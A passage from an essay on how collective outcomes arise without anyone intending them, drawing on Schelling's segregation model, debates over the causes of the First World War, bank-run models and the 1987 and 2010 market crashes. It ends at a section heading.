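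On the random board, residents of either colour had about as many neighbours of the other colour as of their own. On the final board, about five in six neighbours of one group and four in five of the other shared their colour. The number of residents with no neighbours of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling moved the pieces in a different order, two-thirds of the residents ended up with none.

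No resident had asked for segregation. A completely mixed city would also satisfy their preferences, since on a full board with alternating colours, everyone away from the edge has four neighbours of each colour. The residents' aims explain each move and why the moving stops, but not why it stops at a segregated pattern rather than a mixed one. To explain that, we also need to know that residents move one at a time, each looking only at her own surroundings, and that each move makes the place she leaves less attractive to others of her colour and the place she reaches more attractive to them.

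In Schelling's model, strong segregation arises when residents refuse to be outnumbered by their neighbours, and largely disappears when they would accept being outnumbered two to one. When residents wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like them, they ended up with fewer than three neighbours of their own colour for every two of the other. Segregation rose steeply as the share they wanted increased from about 35 to 50 per cent. These results are more specific than the claim that slight preferences lead to strong segregation, which is how people often summarise the model.

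In another version of the model, residents have no aversion to the other colour. Each wants three neighbours of her own colour in the eight squares around her, and does not care whether the remaining squares are empty or occupied by the other colour. The final board was about as segregated as before, with just over 75 per cent of neighbours sharing a colour. We therefore cannot infer from such a map that the groups dislike each other.

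The two models differ in how much the details matter. In Granovetter's model, changing one person can prevent the riot. In Schelling's, the order of moves strongly affects who lives where but has little effect on whether the city is segregated. So we may need to know about one particular person to explain the riot, but we could explain the segregation without knowing who moved first.

### How it happened and how it could have happened

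Neither model describes an actual event. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination, legal or illegal, and the separation of rich from poor, and he conceded that both might be more important than his own subject. *The Schelling Model* (2012) praises the model for showing that individual actions can produce outcomes nobody wants, but denies that the model has anything to do with how racial segregation in America originated.

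Nozick's account of the state raises the same problem. People hire firms to protect them, one firm becomes dominant, and it becomes in effect a minimal sort of state. *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia* points out that no state ever emerged this way and Nozick did not mean the story as history.

Schelling's board is a counterexample to the claim that a segregated city must have had a planner, or that its residents must hate one another. A counterexample only has to be possible, so it refutes these claims even if no city ever became segregated this way. According to Aydinonat, Ullmann-Margalit asks how a pattern came about, or how it could have. These questions call for different evidence. To explain an actual city by Schelling's mechanism, we would need to show that its residents had preferences of roughly the right strength and were free to act on them. We would also have to rule out that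 laws, landlords or lenders had already separated them.

Explaining a riot by people's thresholds risks being circular. If we infer the thresholds from the order in which people joined, the model will fit whatever happened without explaining it. We need separate evidence of what each person would have done, such as their behaviour on earlier occasions.

Some defenders of invisible-hand explanations, whose view Tieffenbach discusses in her 2011 thesis, say that the mechanism need not be the actual cause of an outcome. It may be a "virtual" cause, which explains why the outcome is resilient. Suppose that a city segregated its residents by law and later repealed the law. Schelling points out that if nobody will live in an area where hardly anyone shares her colour, complete segregation is stable, because nobody will move first. The residents' preferences would then explain why segregation outlived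 the law, although they had no part in starting it. Even while the law was in force, those preferences would have kept the city segregated without it. Tieffenbach prefers another defence, that such explanations leave out the accidental features of social life in order to isolate its essential ones. That may suit a philosophical account of what money is, but an explanation of why a particular city is segregated needs to include the accidental features.

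### Conspiracies

Many people who hear that nobody intended a disaster suspect that somebody did. Nozick uses the term "hidden-hand explanations" for explanations showing that an apparently undesigned outcome was planned. He says these explanations tend towards theories of a ruling class or, at the extreme, of a conspiracy.

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked this tendency in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He called it the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that we explain a social event by finding the people who wanted it and planned it. He compared it to Homer's belief that the gods on Olympus had arranged whatever happened at Troy. Popper accepted that people conspire, but he thought their plans rarely succeed, because other people react in ways the planners don't expect. A man who wants to buy a house doesn't want to raise house prices, but he tends to raise them by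 entering the market. Aydinonat quotes Popper as saying that the main task of the theoretical social sciences is to trace unintended consequences of this kind.

In "Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong With Conspiracy Theories?" (1995), the philosopher Charles Pigden replied that hardly anyone holds the view Popper had refuted, that conspiracies explain everything in society. Refuting that view leaves open whether a conspiracy explains a particular event, and conspiracies do explain many events in history. For example, Julius Caesar died because a group of senators secretly planned to kill him and carried out the plan.

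Pigden seems to be right about the logic. Popper's argument gives us a reason to expect plans to go wrong, especially plans whose success depends on what thousands of strangers do. But we can't conclude from it that nobody planned a given bank run, which only evidence about that run can show.

The aggregation mechanism is still needed when someone plans the outcome. Suppose that an agitator knows the altered crowd of one hundred and pays one bystander to break the second window. The agitator intended the riot, and his plan explains why it began. But it worked only because of the thresholds of the other ninety-eight people, who knew nothing about the plan and acted for their own reasons, not to produce a riot. Someone who closes a bank by spreading a rumour depends on the depositors in the same way.

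Nozick also shows that a group capable of planning might itself have arisen without a plan. Rich parents who want their children to do well send them to the same schools. The children marry one another, recruit colleagues from among people they know, and start organisations to discuss public matters with officials. After a generation or two, these families may form something like a ruling class, though none of its founders meant to create one. The class can then maintain itself deliberately.

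### Explaining by good effects

An explanation can also appeal to a purpose without naming anybody who has it. Tuomela (1984), in *Functional and Invisible Hand Explanation of Social Action*, defines a functional explanation as one that accounts for something's presence by its function in some system. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* mentions two famous examples, Émile Durkheim's claim that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity and Karl Marx's view that the state serves the interests of the ruling class. However, the good effects of a practice come after it, so it is unclear how they could help to bring it about unless somebody foresees them and acts for their sake. In that case, the explanation is an ordinary intentional one.

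The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen defended functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). In his view, what explains a practice is a fact that holds before it begins, namely that it *would* have a certain effect. With *E* for the practice and *F* for the effect, such explanations rest on generalisations of the form

(*E* → *F*) → *E*,

or in words, where a practice would have the effect, people come to have the practice. A people may be so placed that a rain dance would hold it together. If peoples in that position regularly take up rain dances, then on Cohen's view the dance exists because it would hold them together. Nothing here requires an effect to precede its cause.

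Elster answered in "Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory" (1982) that this is not enough without an account of the mechanism by which the benefit sustains the practice. A generalisation can hold because something else causes both the practice and the conditions that make it useful. Suppose a long dry season scatters a people, so that a dance would help hold them together, and also gives everyone time to dance. There will then be dances wherever they would be useful, but because of the dry season rather than their usefulness.

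Cohen replied that we can know that a benefit explains something before we know how it does. Naturalists before Darwin had good grounds for thinking that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, even though they could not describe natural selection. This is a fair point about evidence, and Elster's demand looks too strong as a general rule. But the naturalists could compare thousands of species. Social scientists who want to make the same kind of claim about a state or a ceremony have far fewer cases and many more rival explanations, and finding a mechanism is often the only way to tell those explanations apart.

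Curren gives further reasons for caution about the evolutionary version. Many lasting patterns, such as the traffic in stolen guns, contribute nothing to the well-being of society, and some institutions survive by taking on new functions, so we can infer little about their past from their present use. Selection also requires alternatives, and he doubts that the Hopi dances ever competed with other practices that disappeared because they were worse at uniting the group. When a practice lasts because of its good effects, he argues, either somebody saw the effects and protected it, or the separate actions of many people happened to sustain it. The café with bad coffee is filtered out because customers walk a little further for a better cup, without any thought of improving the street.

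## Wars that nobody is said to have wanted

The few dozen men who took Europe to war in the summer of 1914 left telegrams, minutes and diaries, whereas crowds of rioters or depositors rarely leave a record of their reasons. If intentions can explain any collective outcome, they ought to explain the First World War. Yet people often say that nobody wanted it, and historians who have read the same documents still disagree about whether that is true.

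On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, and in early July German leaders secretly endorsed Austria-Hungary's plans to crush the country. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on the 28th. Russia, which saw itself as Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation on the 30th. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later, and Britain joined in when German troops entered Belgium. In *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), a discussion among three historians, the moderator notes that scholars have lately called this an improbable war, because governments had got through earlier Balkan crises without a general war.

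### From Sarajevo to general war

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright considered in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971) in what sense the shots at Sarajevo caused the war. His answer relies on what he called a practical inference, which leads from an aim and a belief to an action. Mircea Flonta's introduction to the Romanian edition, von Wright's *Explicaţie şi înţelegere* (2013), sets out the pattern roughly like this:

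1. From now on, A intends to bring about *p* at time *t*.
2. From now on, A believes that he cannot bring about *p* at *t* unless he does *a* by an earlier time *t′*.
3. Therefore, A sets about doing *a* by the time he thinks *t′* has come, unless he forgets or something prevents him.

This reasoning is the same as the depositor's, but with a deadline. According to von Wright, the shots created a new situation, which gave people a factual basis for practical inferences they could not have made before. In his view, the shots were not enough in the circumstances to bring about a war, and no law connects the two.

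In rough outline, Austrian ministers in July 1914 wanted to hold their empire together, and after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand they believed they had to break Serbia to do it. They therefore sent an ultimatum that they expected Serbia to reject. The Russian government had long wanted to keep its standing in the Balkans, and it now came to believe that this required mobilising its army. German leaders wanted to avoid fighting Russia and France at full strength together. Their war plan relied on defeating France before Russia was ready, so when Russia mobilised, they believed they had to attack immediately. The attack went through Belgium, which gave the British government a reason to fight that it had not had the week before. Most of these aims were years old, but each government's beliefs about what it had to do, and by when, changed from day to day, usually because another government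 had just acted.

Von Wright thought it legitimate to call the shots a cause of the war, though not in David Hume's sense, in which a cause is logically independent of its effect and connected to it by a law. Davidson had argued that reasons meet both conditions, but Raatikainen reports that von Wright denied an intention could ever cause the behaviour. Von Wright's second example is from the Middle Ages. A historian may be right that Poland would not have flourished as it did under Casimir the Great if Germans had not persecuted the Jews, but no law links persecution in one country with prosperity in a neighbouring one. We can follow such a sequence step by step after it has happened, though we could not have predicted it.

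Not everyone accepts that the links are free of causal laws. *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding* (1990) argues that the schema of practical inference is itself a law-like causal principle. Cox (2014), in *The Convergence of Ricœur's and von Wright's Complex Models of History*, adds that von Wright became dissatisfied with his mixture of causal and intentional explanation and revised it. This dispute does not seem to undermine the chain, because Davidson could accept every link in it and call each one a cause.

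It also gives no link special status. Choosing one of an event's many causes as *the* cause is a separate problem, which philosophers call causal selection. Hanssen (2025), in *Applying Alex Broadbent's Reverse Counterfactual Theory to the Outbreak of World War I*, argues that a philosophical theory of causation can simplify such reasoning about 1914.

The schema leaves open what *p* was. In the version above, no government's *p* is a general war, so the war is unintended even though every step towards it has an intentional explanation. If one government was aiming at a general war all along, we could describe the same events as the execution of a plan.

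### Fischer, Clark and Trachtenberg

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in books of 1961 and 1969 that Germany bore the main responsibility for the First World War. As Robert Jervis summarises it in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), instability at home and the belief that time favoured Russia gave German leaders a strong drive to fight before Russian rearmament peaked in 1917. Part of Fischer's evidence is a meeting on 8 December 1912, at which Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the army's General Staff, argued that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better. The navy was not ready, and the emperor reluctantly agreed to wait. According to Fischer, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg then came round to a pro-war policy and told the emperor that they had to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war.

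The American historian Marc Trachtenberg looked up the memorandum that Fischer cites for the last claim. In it, Bethmann calls the army's and navy's proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first glance and insists that the public should learn nothing of any preparations, which fits poorly with the idea that he was preparing the nation for war. The historian Stephen Schuker replies in the same forum that Trachtenberg greatly exaggerates Fischer's faults and that much of the case survives. Even if Fischer is right about 1912, a wish to fight sooner or later is only a reason that German leaders had, and he still needs to show that they acted on it in July 1914.

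Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) does not blame the war on a single culprit. The leaders Clark describes are alert and calculating but do not see that their moves are leading to catastrophe. The book sold very well in Germany. John Röhl, one of Fischer's supporters, attributes this to a popular longing for a national past without guilt, which might explain the sales but has no bearing on whether Clark is right.

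Trachtenberg agrees with neither. He doubts the "war by timetable" theory, A. J. P. Taylor's phrase for the claim that mobilisation plans carried governments into war before the diplomats could settle anything. He thinks those who ordered mobilisation knew what it meant. He argues that the Russians and the French were duplicitous about their moves, and that this shows they knew the risks.

Fischer had argued that Russia's mobilisation need not have led to war, and he quoted Chancellor Bethmann, who told Prussian ministers on 30 July that Russia did not want a war and that Austria had forced it to mobilise. Trachtenberg counts this among Fischer's misuses of evidence. The dates support Trachtenberg, because Berlin learned of Russia's general mobilisation only on 31 July. Bethmann must have been talking about the earlier partial mobilisation against Austria.

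If Trachtenberg is right, the war was foreseen. It could still have been unintended, since the tsar may have expected a war without mobilising to bring one about, just as the herders expect a ruined pasture without grazing their animals to ruin it. Dale Copeland, a political scientist, thinks the order of the mobilisations is a distraction from the question of which outcome each government preferred. He argues that Germany preferred war, while France and Russia would have chosen the status quo.

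### Which war?

Much of the disagreement depends on which war people mean. A *local* war is between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. A *continental* war adds Germany, Russia and France, and a *world* war adds Britain and its empire. One declaration may begin all three, but a leader can intend to start the local war without intending to start a continental or world war.

Hardly anyone denies that Austrian leaders intended a local war and that German leaders encouraged them. Historians disagree more about the continental war. Konrad Jarausch argued in 1969 that Bethmann preferred a local war and was willing to gamble on a continental one, but wanted to avoid a world war. Copeland reverses the first two preferences. He believes that German leaders preferred a continental war to a localised punishment of Serbia because this might be their last good chance to fight Russia. Jarausch therefore treats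 the continental war as a risk that Bethmann accepted for the sake of something else, whereas Copeland treats it as the German leaders' aim.

It is much harder to find anyone who planned a world war. Bethmann, the German chancellor, hid how strongly Germany was backing Austria, partly because he feared that British opinion would turn against him. It is harder still to find anyone who aimed at four years of fighting and millions of dead. Van Evera (1984) reports that Europeans increasingly expected wars to be short and decisive, and that Bethmann spoke of a "brief storm".

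So Fischer could be right about the continental war and Clark about the catastrophe. Some people did want the attack on Serbia, but probably nobody wanted the war that resulted.

### How defensive aims produce a threat

Governments that want only to be safe can still make war more likely. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, which he calls the security dilemma. Householders mostly don't have this problem, because they can protect themselves without endangering others, for example by putting bars on their windows.

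Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whether or not anyone in London intended this. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring the British nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers Grey half right, because Grey overlooked the threat to Germany's colonies and trade.

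On land the problem was worse. If Germany fought either France or Russia alone and won, it would dominate the continent, even if it had not set out to. So neither France nor Russia could safely stay out of the other's war with Germany. Together they made Germany less safe, and German generals responded with a plan to defeat France quickly, which threatened France. All three countries could give defensive reasons for what they did, but their actions left them all in more danger.

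Jervis argues that the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending. If defending is easier, a frightened government can dig trenches, which threaten nobody. If attacking is easier, the safest course may be to strike first, and each side knows that the other is thinking the same. In 1914 people acted on a mistaken belief about which was easier. Van Evera writes that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage, while Europeans grew more convinced that attackers had it. Jervis thinks that if the combatants had known the truth, they would have rushed for their own trenches. War might have broken out anyway, but without the same pressure to strike first.

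He concludes that it is partly misleading to ask whether Germany went to war to become a world power or to protect a weakening ally, because war looked like the best route to both. That seems right about motives, but it does not make the war unintended, because a general who attacks to be safe still intends the attack. The security dilemma explains how he could come to intend it without wanting anything that belongs to his neighbour. Neither side intended the fear that its precautions caused in the other.

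### Why they did not settle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) finds accounts of unwanted wars incomplete. Suppose a state arms to protect itself and frightens its neighbour into attacking. War harms both states, so a full explanation must also cover why they did not make a deal first. Fearon applies the same reasoning to wars that leaders supposedly wanted. Even the winner would have done better to get the same result without fighting, so saying that leaders wanted a war does not explain it.

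Suppose states A and B both claim a territory. If they settle, A gets a share *x* and B gets 1 − *x*. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and fighting costs them *c*_A and *c*_B. War is then worth *p* − *c*_A to A and 1 − *p* − *c*_B to B. With a winning chance of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1 to each side, both can expect

0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

A therefore prefers any share *x* above 0.4 to war. B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 0.4, so *x* must be below 0.6. Both would rather accept any *x* between 0.4 and 0.6 than fight. In general the range runs from *p* − *c*_A to *p* + *c*_B, so its width is the sum of what the two would lose by fighting.

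The result assumes that the states can divide what they are fighting over and that they do not enjoy gambling. Fearon finds both assumptions plausible. Even rivals for a throne, which looks indivisible, can compensate each other with money or land.

He sees two main reasons why rational leaders might still miss the range. One is that they know things about themselves that the other side does not know, and have reason to lie about them. Suppose A can make a single demand, and doesn't know whether a war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. If the cost is 0.1, B will accept any demand up to 0.6; if it is 0.3, B will accept up to 0.8. A can safely demand 0.6. But if A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that B's cost is the higher one, a demand for 0.8 is worth on average

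0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

So A demands 0.8, and one time in four this leads to war. B cannot prevent this by announcing that its cost is only 0.1, because B would say the same if its cost were 0.3.

Something like this happened in July 1914. On the 21st the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Bethmann also concealed things. To avoid looking like the aggressor, he did not ask the British directly what they would do, and he pretended to go along with Grey's proposal for a conference. Grey may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

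A government can make its words more credible by doing something risky, such as mobilising. But the signal works only if the risk of war is real enough to deter a less determined government from sending it. On 26 July, Bethmann worried that France and Britain might support Russia without believing that "for us mobilization means war". He thought they might take it for a bluff and respond with one of their own.

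Fearon's other reason is that states may agree about everything and still be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose that whichever state strikes first wins with probability 0.65. Each will keep the peace only if its share is above 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, and they cannot both have more than 0.55. Both would still do better with an even split than with war, but neither can be sure that the other will not attack. Fearon doubts that this alone explains 1914, since the same governments had lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks the supposed advantage of striking first narrowed the range of possible settlements, so that a few aggressive signals were enough to commit both sides.

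A change in relative power can have a similar effect. Suppose the two states divide the territory afresh every year, and each values a given share next year at nine-tenths of the same share this year. B has an even chance of winning a war now, but only one chance in five from next year. Owning the whole territory permanently is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so fighting now is worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 to B. If B waits, A can give it everything this year, but from next year A can cut B's share to 0.19 a year, so waiting is worth only about 2.7 to B. Both would prefer an equal split every year, worth 5 to each, to war. A would promise this split, but nobody can hold A to the promise once A is stronger. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts of power like this one underlie several kinds of commitment problem, including the advantage of striking first.

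With Russia as A and Germany as B, this resembles the preventive war that Fischer described. Schuker objects that German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. In Fearon's model they did not need any, because a declining state fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects an attack. German leaders did need to believe that the shift in power would be large and that their losses in this war would not be too great, and they were badly wrong about the losses.

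When A demands too much because it misjudges B, A intends the demand but only risks war. When B attacks because its power is declining, B intends the war, although it would have preferred a settlement that A could be trusted to keep.

### The objection that somebody gave the order

Armies usually cross a frontier only when somebody orders them to, whereas a bank can close without anyone ordering it. It therefore seems that no war is wholly unintended. In 1914, for example, Emperor Franz Joseph declared war on Serbia, Tsar Nicholas II ordered Russia's mobilisation and Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered Germany's.

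The objection is correct about each order, and it refutes the claim that Europe went to war in 1914 without anybody intending to fight. But the general war resulted from many orders, and no one person gave them all. Franz Joseph ordered an attack on Serbia. He did not order Russia to respond, and it would have suited him better if Russia had backed down.

Some orders are also threats, meant to win concessions. Trachtenberg points out that governments in July 1914 could not negotiate first and move towards war only if that failed, because the danger of war was largely what gave them a reason to compromise. A leader who makes such a threat may therefore intend the *risk* of war without intending war, as a gambler intends to stake his money but not to lose it. If war comes, he cannot say that it surprised him, and many people would probably call it intentional, as people did with the harm caused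 by Knobe's chairman.

We can distinguish a leader who risked war from one who wanted it by asking how he would have reacted if the other side had backed down. When Wilhelm read Serbia's conciliatory reply to the ultimatum on 28 July, he wrote that it removed every reason for war. Moltke, who had wanted war sooner rather than later since at least 1912, would probably have been disappointed by a settlement. Both men were part of the same government, so if they wanted different things, it is not obvious what "Germany" intended that week.

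## Market crashes

A bank run or stock market crash can happen without anyone planning it, and many participants lose money. Economists and regulators have asked investors why they sold, and have sometimes traced their orders second by second. This evidence makes it easier than usual to see how much of a crash the sellers' reasons explain.

### A sound bank that can fail

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) describes how a run can destroy a bank even when its assets are good. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical example. A hundred people each deposit $1, and the bank puts the money into loans that double in value over two periods, here called years. If the bank calls in a loan after one year, it gets back only what it lent. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after a year and the other 75 can wait, but no depositor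 knows in advance which group she will be in. The bank offers everyone $1.28 after one year or about $1.81 after two. Someone who held the loans herself would get $1 after one year or $2 after two. A cautious person prefers the bank's offer because it pays more if she needs the money early.

When the first year ends, each patient depositor has to decide whether to wait. Suppose she expects only the 25 who need cash to withdraw. The bank calls in $32 of loans to pay them, the remaining $68 doubles to $136, and each person who waited receives

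136 / 75 ≈ 1.81.

That is more than $1.28, so she waits. Suppose instead that she expects everyone to withdraw. At $1.28 each, the bank's $100 will pay only 78 people. She gets nothing if she waits but has a 78 per cent chance of $1.28 if she queues, so she queues.

If she expects *n* withdrawals, she expects waiting to pay 2(100 − 1.28*n*) / (100 − *n*), or nothing if those withdrawals would exhaust the bank's money.

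| Withdrawals she expects after one year | Payment for waiting | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 | waits |
| 50 | $1.44 | waits |
| 60 | $1.16 | withdraws |
| 79 or more | $0 | withdraws |

Waiting is no longer worthwhile for a patient depositor if she expects more than 56.25 per cent of depositors to withdraw. If all the patient depositors expect 25 withdrawals, or all expect 100, their expectation will be correct, so both outcomes are equilibria. If they all expected 60, everybody would withdraw, and their expectation would be wrong.

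The depositors want the same things in both equilibria, and the bank's loans are equally good. Unlike the herders, who did best by adding a cow whatever the others did, a patient depositor would rather leave her money in the bank if the others do. She resembles a member of Granovetter's crowd, except that she acts on a forecast of what others will do instead of waiting to see it.

An intentional explanation can include a depositor's forecast, since it is one of her beliefs, but it must also explain why so many people made the same forecast at once. Diamond and Dybvig allow almost anything that everyone sees to trigger this shared forecast, such as a bad earnings report, a run on another bank or even sunspots. Diamond adds that a newspaper story could start a run even if many readers knew it was false, because they might expect other readers to believe it. He also recommends that banks have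 large lobbies, because passers-by who see a queue in the street may conclude that a run has begun.

The bank could prevent the run by announcing that it will close the counter after 25 withdrawals. A patient depositor would then get her $1.81 however many people panicked, so she would have no reason to panic. But if the bank does not know how many people will need cash, it may close the counter before some of them can withdraw. Government deposit insurance avoids this problem and, like the withdrawal limit, does not change what anyone wants. In the simplest version of the model, the insurance also costs nothing, because people who know the government would pay them have no reason to run.

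The model shows how a run can happen to a sound bank, but it can't be used to predict which equilibrium depositors will end up in, or to determine whether a particular bank was sound. An older view, which Diamond and Dybvig trace to the economist Irving Fisher, is that depositors run because the bank's assets no longer cover its debts. Each depositor then has a reason to hurry even before predicting what the others will do. A queue outside a bank looks the same in both cases, so evidence of whether the bank was sound has to come from its books.

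### What investors reported in 1987

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, fell by 31 per cent between the close of trading on 13 October 1987 and the close on 19 October. It fell by 22.6 per cent on the 19th alone, far more than on either of the two worst days of 1929.

In the week of the October 1987 crash, the American economist Robert Shiller posted questionnaires to 2,000 individual and 1,000 institutional investors. He received 889 replies, 605 from individuals. He listed recent news stories and asked respondents how important each had been to them. They gave the highest ratings to reports of the price falls themselves, and he found no other story or rumour from that Monday or the preceding weekend that could explain their behaviour. About two-thirds blamed the crash on investor psychology rather than fundamentals such as profits or interest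 rates. *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui, 1988) reports a later survey of investors in Japan, who had mostly been thinking about the fall in American prices.

Shiller's results count against the idea that investors were all responding to some dramatic news that historians have missed. They also suggest that each investor's reason for selling was largely that others had sold. But most of those who *bought* on the 19th had also thought beforehand that shares were overpriced, so that belief cannot by itself explain why the others sold. Fewer than a third of the people he wrote to replied, and those who did were reporting their motives after the event. People can be wrong about which of their motives they acted on, as Davidson's poisoner illustrates.

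Even if every answer was accurate, a survey of motives could not show how large the crash would be. Suppose that every fall of 1 per cent prompts sales that push prices down by a further *k* per cent. An initial fall of 2 per cent then grows to roughly

2(1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = 2 / (1 − *k*).

If *k* is 0.5, prices fall by 4 per cent in total. If it is 0.9, they fall by 20 per cent. If it reaches 1, they keep falling until something else stops them. When an investor says she sold because prices were falling, we can infer that *k* is greater than zero. She cannot know whether it is 0.5 or 0.9, because that depends on how much everyone else sells and who is willing to buy.

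### Portfolio insurance

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady, studied transactions instead of motives. It traced the first falls to two announcements on 14 October. The American trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than financial markets had expected, and members of Congress were proposing to end tax benefits for financing takeovers. To explain why a fall with such ordinary causes became a crash, the Commission focused largely on a practice called portfolio insurance.

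Portfolio insurance was a trading rule, not an insurance policy. A pension fund that wanted to gain from rising prices without risking large losses hired an adviser, who used a computer model to calculate how much of the fund to keep in shares at each level of the market. When prices fell, the adviser reduced the fund's exposure to shares, usually by selling stock index futures (contracts whose value follows that of a basket of shares), because this was quicker and cheaper than selling the shares themselves. Traders known as index arbitrageurs bought futures when they became cheap relative to shares and sold the shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

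By Friday 16 October the market had fallen by about 10 per cent. Under a typical model, a fall of that size meant selling more than 20 per cent of a portfolio. Portfolio insurers administered at least $60 billion, so they should already have sold at least $12 billion of shares, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday.

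Other traders could see that the insurers were behind in their selling. Some sold ahead of them, hoping to buy back at lower prices, and this pushed prices down and led the insurers' models to signal further sales. These traders foresaw the fall and hoped to profit from it, but they weren't necessarily selling in order to cause it. Each wanted to sell at a high price, so any drop caused by her own sales worked against her. On the 19th, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, plus futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion.

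Portfolio insurance may also have helped raise prices before the crash. Pension funds that used it typically bought more shares than before, because they believed they could sell quickly if the market fell. Any one of them probably could have, but the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms concluded that they had relied on an "illusion of liquidity" that vanished when everyone tried to sell at once. This closely resembles Elster's counterfinality, in which people act on a belief that could be true of any one of them but not of all.

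Shiller, however, found that portfolio insurance accounted for only a small part of the selling that investors had planned in advance to limit their losses. This seems compatible with the Commission's account, because each investor counts once in a survey, while a handful of managers with billions of dollars each can account for much of a day's selling. But his result suggests that price drops would have caused some further drops even without computer models, because many investors had simpler rules of their own for selling when prices fell.

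### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their findings on 30 September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) includes them. They did not name the seller at the centre of their account, but a Reuters story carried by NBC 5 had already identified it as Waddell & Reed, a money manager based in Kansas.

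Waddell & Reed wanted to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned, so it decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of American shares. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, so with the index at about 1,100 the order came to roughly $4.1 billion. Waddell & Reed used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", as the regulators put it (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010).

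The program began selling at 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when prices were already falling and buyers were becoming scarce. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 these firms sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the E-mini fell by about 3 per cent.

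They then began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, which was about half of all trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price fell another 1.7 per cent. Buy orders had fallen from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

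At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise, although Waddell & Reed's program kept selling until about 2:51. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the E-mini fell from about 1142 at 2 p.m. to a low of about 1056 and was back up to about 1113 at 3 p.m., so it had regained about two-thirds of the loss.

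Many individual shares fell later and further than the E-mini. Trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved sharply, and some sell orders met only token offers to buy, which nobody had expected to be used. Between 2:40 and 3:00, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The 9 per cent rule helps to explain how selling led to more selling. If traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program aims to sell 9,000 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the minute's total reaches 200,000, the program aims to sell 18,000, even though there are no new buyers. Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprints the regulators' warning that high trading volume does not always mean a market can absorb large orders.

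Waddell & Reed had sold the same number of contracts in one day before. That time, it combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the sale took more than five hours. Its aim was presumably much the same both times, which suggests that the choice of rule mattered. However, the comparison is imperfect because the market on 6 May was already under strain.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported doubts within the industry about the regulators' account, and CME Group argued that its own markets had worked properly. Traders exchanged about 1.6 million E-mini contracts between 2 and 3 p.m., so even the whole order was less than 5 per cent of that hour's trading. But much of that trading consisted of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. It seems more relevant to compare the order with the number of people willing to buy and keep the contracts, and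 by that measure it was very large.

### Did the fast traders cause it?

Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors examined this question in a 2017 paper in the *Journal of Finance*. Their records linked every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before it to an account. They sorted the accounts by trading pattern and compared how high-frequency traders behaved during the crash and on the earlier days. These traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell, and they did not take on large holdings to steady the market.

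This is good evidence against the claim that high-frequency traders started the crash by doing something unusual, but they may still have contributed to it. A habit that does no harm in a calm market can make a fall worse when a very large seller arrives. The traders' habits were the same on 5 May and 6 May, so they are a poor explanation of why prices collapsed on the second day and not the first. They may still help explain why a large sale turned into a collapse.

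### A trader who meant to deceive

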